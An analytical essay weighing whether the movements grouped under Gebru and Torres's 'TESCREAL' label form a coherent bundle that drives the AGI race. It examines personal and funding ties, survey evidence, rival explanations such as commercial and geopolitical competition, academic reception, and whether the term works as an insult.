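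Andreessen's expectations for AI are much more modest than Verdon's. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, whereas many AI safety advocates expect systems that could kill everyone or take apart the asteroid belt to build a home for immortals. On this description, Andreessen doesn't expect a singularity. That is hard to reconcile with Brennan's 2024 essay, which described both Andreessen and Yudkowsky as assuming that the future would soon become very strange. Brennan may have changed their mind about Andreessen or stressed different parts of his views, but either way the comparison depends heavily on which accelerationist one picks. Torres's essay uses Verdon, whose cosmic ambitions are close to Yudkowsky's, while Brennan uses Andreessen.

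Each side also has a reason to think its own list settles the question. Torres wants to know what future these people are working towards, and anyone who rejects a posthuman future has grounds to oppose both camps. Brennan is interested in what they expect to happen and what they recommend. A legislator deciding whether to halt the training of a new model will hear contrary advice from Yudkowsky and Verdon, and their shared hope for a civilisation among the stars won't help much with that decision. That hope is more useful than their disagreement to a historian who wants to know why both men regard superintelligence as the central event of the age.

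### People, offices and money

The ties between leading figures are the best-documented part of the case for unity. According to Torres, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were both active in the Extropian movement and later founded the Singularity Summit with Thiel. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel to work at the Singularity Institute. Goertzel took the term "AGI" from Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Ord co-wrote an article with Bostrom defending transhumanism and took a post at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute before he helped found effective altruism. Nick Beckstead, whom Torres regards as a co-founder of longtermism, was an early effective altruist and active on LessWrong.

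The ties extend to AI companies. Religion News Service reports that Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky, who now wants the work stopped, shows how a doomer can contribute to the race he opposes. Many of Anthropic's founders had links to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was among Anthropic's early backers, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres describes Anthropic as "essentially an EA company".

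These connections go well beyond coincidence, so Gebru and Torres did not pick seven unrelated movements. But Yudkowsky or Bostrom appears in most of the connections, and nearly all of them concern founders and funders. A list that starts from the best-connected people will always show a dense network. To learn how typical the network is, someone would have to start from a neutral list, such as the researchers who wrote the most-cited AI papers or the founders of all the large AI companies, and count how many have such ties.

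Social ties are also better evidence of contact than of agreement. Brennan has regularly attended parties where about half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct. Some of Brennan's friends work at Anthropic, while other people Brennan knows see the company as part of the problem. Gebru is right that these people meet constantly, but they disagree sharply on the question that matters most to them.

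Evidence about ordinary members has to come from surveys. Effective altruists and LessWrong readers both survey their own communities, and these surveys can measure how many people belong to both and which causes they put first. But respondents volunteer, and the most committed members are the most likely to see the invitation and answer it. Someone who reads one book on effective altruism and sets up a monthly donation for bed nets may never hear of the survey. The results therefore probably exaggerate how much the communities overlap.

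The few available figures suggest that the movements' members vary. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, a quarter of users had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, a route into Rationalism that requires no knowledge of the Extropians. Torres says that many TESCREALists are on the right, and that many would count as far right, but most effective altruists lean left, according to a figure given by Bentham's Bulldog. Location may matter too. An effective altruist in Washington, D.C., replying to Brennan's essay, wrote that the behaviour and beliefs labelled TESCREALism did not match the people they knew, and half-jokingly allowed that San Francisco might be different.

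### Is nearly everyone in Silicon Valley a transhumanist?

Torres's essay makes a much larger claim about numbers, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. Torres says many don't use the word because the belief is so common there that it goes without saying, just as people rarely announce that the Earth is round. Torres supports the claim with statements by prominent people but gives no survey. The essay opens at an imaginary party whose guests are based on real people. They all want superintelligence and a posthuman civilisation in space, but Torres chose the guests, and they include heads of AI companies and well-known theorists. Even these guests disagree about a lot. One would accept the slaughter of every human being if creating worthy successors required it, while another thinks people who want to stay as they are should be left in peace.

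A reader of the essay guessed that transhumanists, by Torres's definition, make up 5 to 10 per cent of adults in Silicon Valley and less than 20 per cent of employees at tech companies. R. U. Sirius, a writer with long-standing ties to transhumanism, interviewed Torres for the magazine *Mindplex*, partly to find out whether many people accept the whole bundle. He planned to poll the magazine's readers and veterans of the transhumanist scene afterwards. Such a poll could show how transhumanists regard the acronym, but it would reveal little about the beliefs of tech employees in general.

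The claim also conflicts with the 2024 paper, in which Gebru and Torres acknowledged that not everyone associated with building AGI holds these worldviews. Brennan notes that many people in tech, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Torres can correctly answer that people may hold a belief without knowing its name, but a survey would then need questions about the belief itself. By Torres's definition, a transhumanist wants to produce at least one new species, but an engineer who hopes for a drug that adds thirty healthy years to life may not want that.

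## How academics judge the term

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI, rejects the TESCREAL framing. He told Religion News Service in 2026 that it is "highly polemical" and "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". He also thinks the term has had little serious scholarly engagement, and blames this on how Gebru and Torres treat critics on social media. If he is right about the cause, academics who dislike the term have kept quiet, so the published literature makes it look more popular among academics than it is.

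Torres replied that the term is still new and that people use it with "growing frequency". Torres added that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this dangerous and powerful. This reply addresses the tone of the work but not the missing history. Torres takes up the history in the essay for sceptics, challenging Lazar by name to explain the race to build superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies, which Torres says can't be done.

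### Does the explanation need all seven?

Torres asks for an exhaustive explanation, which has to include every contributing cause, however small. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that, on one account, deep learning, the method behind today's AI, revived in the 2010s because chips suited to parallel processing had become widely available. Manufacturers had developed many of those chips for video games. An exhaustive history of the race would therefore have to mention video games, but nobody would say that they drive the race. Torres could win the challenge without showing that any one of the seven ideologies mattered much.

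The seven movements also can't all have launched the AI race, given the dates. DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, when the people who would soon call themselves effective altruists were focused on global poverty, and seven years before the word "longtermism" existed. Goertzel published his cosmist manifesto that same year. Ideas can be older than their names, and Bostrom was writing about existential risk by 2002, but effective altruism became involved in the race later, most clearly through funding for Anthropic.

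Lazar's quoted remarks don't list the strands he has in mind, but the obvious candidate is AI research itself. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the goal of human-level AI to a 1955 text by John McCarthy and others, more than thirty years before the first Extropians. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, to I. J. Good in 1965. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, go back further, to the historian Henry Adams. They report that Adams worked out a law of accelerating progress in 1904 from the growth of coal extraction, and later predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

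This tradition partly overlaps with the bundle. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records that the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec became associated with transhumanism. Still, researchers aimed for human-level AI for half a century without companies racing to build it. Gebru and Torres can argue that the TESCREAL movements supplied the urgency and some of the early money for the race, while their critics can credit better chips and larger investments with making an old ambition look achievable.

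Commercial competition is another cause. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI suits venture capital because its promises are vast, vague and far off, so nobody can check them now and investors keep paying. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a single round, at a valuation of $300 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves treats this explanation as compatible with ideology, since the hype also advances what the paper calls a "cyberlibertarian and longtermist programme". But an investor can want the returns without caring about the programme. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial definition of AGI that doesn't mention posthumans, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

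Governments have their own reasons to race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes the race but reconstructs the case for it. The argument is that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a rival is already trying to build it or soon will, and that one's own country should therefore get there first. Someone could accept this argument and still find the idea of uploading minds repellent.

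Torres has a good answer to some of this, which is that people don't always give their real reasons. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI, describes companies using rivalry between states to avoid regulation. It also lists goals that people deliberately pursuing superintelligence have but seldom state, including reversing ageing, upgrading humans and uploading minds.

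The causes also reinforce each other. Fisher and Severini point out that believing AGI will transform the world creates pressure to build it first. For example, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) reports in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, from off-the-record conversations, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like the Singularity soon. He says this expectation was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced AI chips.

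If Farrell is right, an idea from the TESCREAL movements affected the policy of a great power. But the officials only had to believe that AI would soon improve itself. They didn't have to want a posthuman future, which Torres now treats as the essential belief. So the history supports a narrower claim than the one about all seven ideologies, namely that singularitarian predictions spread well beyond the people who shared the movement's hopes.

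### Driving a decision or accompanying it

An ideology drove a decision if people would have decided differently without it. This is hard to establish when belief and self-interest favor the same choice, as they often do here. The science journalist Adam Becker, interviewed by Hendrix (2025) for *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, called the leaders of the industry "true believers" whose philosophy holds that their own interests and humanity's coincide. If Becker is right, both sincere belief and greed would lead them to build a bigger model, so building one is not evidence for either.

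Decisions where the two conflict are more informative. Farrell writes that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they didn't trust commercial interests to get AGI right. Profit can't easily explain that choice, which came years before ChatGPT. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI also suggests a motive other than profit, though a document from 2015 would be better evidence than a later tribute.

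Later events fit the ideological explanation less well. Training large models required enormous sums from commercial backers. When OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put safety before profit, fired Altman in 2023, he returned with Microsoft's support and the sceptics on the board lost their seats. The board's stated complaint was lack of candour, so the dispute was only partly about mission and money, but the commercial side won. Ideology seems to have done more to start OpenAI than to keep it going. Torres, who has said the profit motive is about half of the picture, might agree.

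Comparing companies would be a better test. Suppose the founders of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, turned out to want AGI just as much despite having had no contact with any of the seven movements. Then profit and rivalry would be enough to sustain the race today, even if Extropians and singularitarians had first made the goal respectable. If companies without such ties mostly built narrower products, Torres's case would be much stronger.

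Farrell compares the problem to Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation helped to create modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that the quest for eternal life may similarly have produced AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative to fund, but adds, "Perhaps not".

### One conception of AI safety

Research on AI safety could still be worthwhile even if the ideologies did drive the race. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas address this point in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024, first released in December 2023). They describe a stereotyped "Ethics" camp that worries about discrimination and other present harms, and a stereotyped "Alignment" camp that worries about losing control of powerful AI. They think the division is largely false because many people hold views from both sides or neither.

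Bristow and colleagues borrow a distinction from John Rawls to discuss TESCREAL. A concept is a general idea that most people can accept, such as justice, and a conception is a particular account of what it requires. A libertarian and a socialist share the concept of justice but have different conceptions of it. They say the ideas criticised as TESCREAL belong to one conception of AI safety, which includes a view about AGI's place in human history. Someone who rejects that view can still want AI to be safe, and can work out a better conception.

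For example, testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon is worthwhile whether or not humanity should spread across the galaxy. The distinction is less helpful when an objectionable premise about the cosmic future is part of the case for the research, as with an argument that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs ending poverty.

Bristow and colleagues do not say that the critics are wrong about the bundle. They leave the question of how far "corrupt ideologies" have influenced the Alignment movement to future research, and note that Gebru and Torres themselves are unsure how much support there is among AI developers. They also list ways in which talk of extinction benefits technology companies, such as publicity and favourable regulation. But they want critics to acknowledge good faith where it exists and to offer people a way to change their work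 without treating the whole agenda as morally impure. Farrell, who is critical of the ideology, thinks the great majority of people in this community are probably not unusually hypocritical.

The paper also gives Lazar some indirect support. It withholds some of its references and doesn't name the people who commented on drafts, citing the sensitivity of the topic. It doesn't specify whose reaction was the concern, and it may have been both sides'.

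### What scholars do with it

Academic papers that cite Gebru and Torres are easy to find, but few test whether the seven movements form a bundle. *Whose Safety?* relies most heavily on the idea that they do. It takes from Gebru and Torres the claim that the AI safety movement has roots in eugenics, and concludes that the movement's neglect of anti-Blackness is no accident. It then analyses 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, only eight mention race, and none names Black communities.

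These figures are striking, but they partly reflect the method. Language models used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into exactly one category. The definition of AI ethics included discrimination, while the definition of AI safety covered topics such as misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally count as ethics. The study describes its definitions as the main design decision, and part of its complaint is that the field divides its work this way. The count still can't show that eugenics caused the division. Safety researchers might leave out race because of their movement's origins or because another field already studied it.

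Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the *First Monday* paper for its engineering argument about testing, and their case against AGI as a research goal doesn't depend on the bundle. One of them, Jacob Metcalf, co-edited the special issue in which Gebru and Torres published. Metcalf and one author of *Whose Safety?* work at the research institute Data & Society, where Torres is an affiliate scholar. Some of the citations therefore come from colleagues and are not signs of wider acceptance, though this is no reason to dismiss anyone's work.

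*From Artificial Intelligence to the Stars* (Biały, 2024), an article for the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, adopts the word "tescrealism" and discusses each of the movements in turn. Biały, who studies the politics of digital technology, says that tescrealism is "not a unified movement" and that few people would call themselves tescrealists, but on the next page calls it "a highly influential movement", well funded and well institutionalised. The first description fits the evidence better. Biały also suggests that tescrealism might serve the economic interests of Silicon Valley billionaires, who could replace it with another philosophy once it stopped being useful. On that view, the ideology justifies decisions people would have made anyway, which is nearly the opposite of Torres's claim that it drives those decisions.

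Fisher and Severini come closest to an independent examination, although they cite Gebru and Torres only in passing and use a different term. They call people who expect AGI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". They find that these people disagree in public about when AGI will come and whether it will be good, but share assumptions about history and technological progress. Most of these assumptions go back to one movement, singularitarianism. Mustafa Suleyman, for example, distances himself from the movement but repeats its central argument, that the exponential growth of computing power is part of a larger pattern that will continue.

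In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also rejected the singularitarians' arguments and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini object that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, so the forecasts may reflect the outlook that Bostrom was trying to avoid. Their study supports Gebru and Torres's claim that shared assumptions lie beneath the quarrels, but it gives much less support to the other six letters of the acronym.

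Scholars of religion have been more interested in Torres's claim that the movement is a secular religion. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who wrote about the TESCREAL ideologies in a book, told Religion News Service that they are more influential than most of the world's religions. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026), part of a forum on religion and AI, quotes Torres on atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that religion had provided. Another contributor to the forum proposes "AI secular religion" as "an anchoring term" for studying how people attach miracles to a coming age. Such comparisons can explain why a belief appeals to people, but they don't show whether it is false.

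Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, reached a similar view. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes an "ideology of technological salvation", which Farrell summarises as "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". Torres says Becker wrote this before coming across the work on TESCREAL. Like Gebru and Torres, Becker connects the ideology with eugenics.

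Two critics noticed the same outlook separately, which is good evidence that Gebru and Torres did not invent it. It is weaker evidence about what the outlook caused, because both critics were reading many of the same people, and reading Yudkowsky and Kurzweil explains what they hoped for but not why Microsoft invested. Becker's version also doesn't need an acronym. Farrell's review of Becker's book traces OpenAI's origins to longtermists, rationalists and believers in the Singularity, without mentioning Extropians or cosmists.

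### Is the term an insult?

Torres concedes in the essay for sceptics that calling TESCREAL a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate". Torres and Gebru introduced it, Torres explains, to describe people they consider dangerous and "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.)". Torres thinks that those people can reasonably dislike the name but that it still applies to them.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that one could say the same of any slur. The commenter thought Torres had spent the first two thirds of the essay describing the word's targets only as people who hope for a posthuman future among the stars, and had then admitted that the word was an accusation of racism and eugenics. The commenter said the essay had plenty of sources for the hopes but none for the accusations. The *First Monday* paper does offer evidence of prejudice, so Torres has given the accusations some support.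 But the commenter is right that a word can refer to exactly the people it is meant to and still be an insult.

An insulting word can also be accurate. A hostile critic popularised "Impressionist" in 1874 to mock Monet and his friends, and art historians use it today because they can tell which paintings it fits without sharing the critic's contempt. "TESCREAList" could work the same way if it meant only someone who believes we should create posthumans. A researcher could then find out whether Altman believes that without first deciding whether he is a racist.

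Torres wants the word both to identify people who believe in posthumans and to accuse them of racism. If racism is part of its meaning, then a belief in posthumans is not enough to make someone a TESCREAList. Otherwise, anyone who makes that accusation needs separate evidence for each person or group. A reader who sees a stranger called a TESCREAList cannot tell whether the writer has shown that the person is racist or only that they believe in posthumans.

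Torres adds that using the acronym amounts to citing Torres and Gebru, so people who dislike them avoid it. An academic who uses the word therefore signals an allegiance as well as naming a subject. "Transformationalist" has no such history, and many of the people it describes would probably accept it. But it refers to a forecast, and it covers people who dread a posthuman future as well as those who want one, so it can't replace Torres's term.
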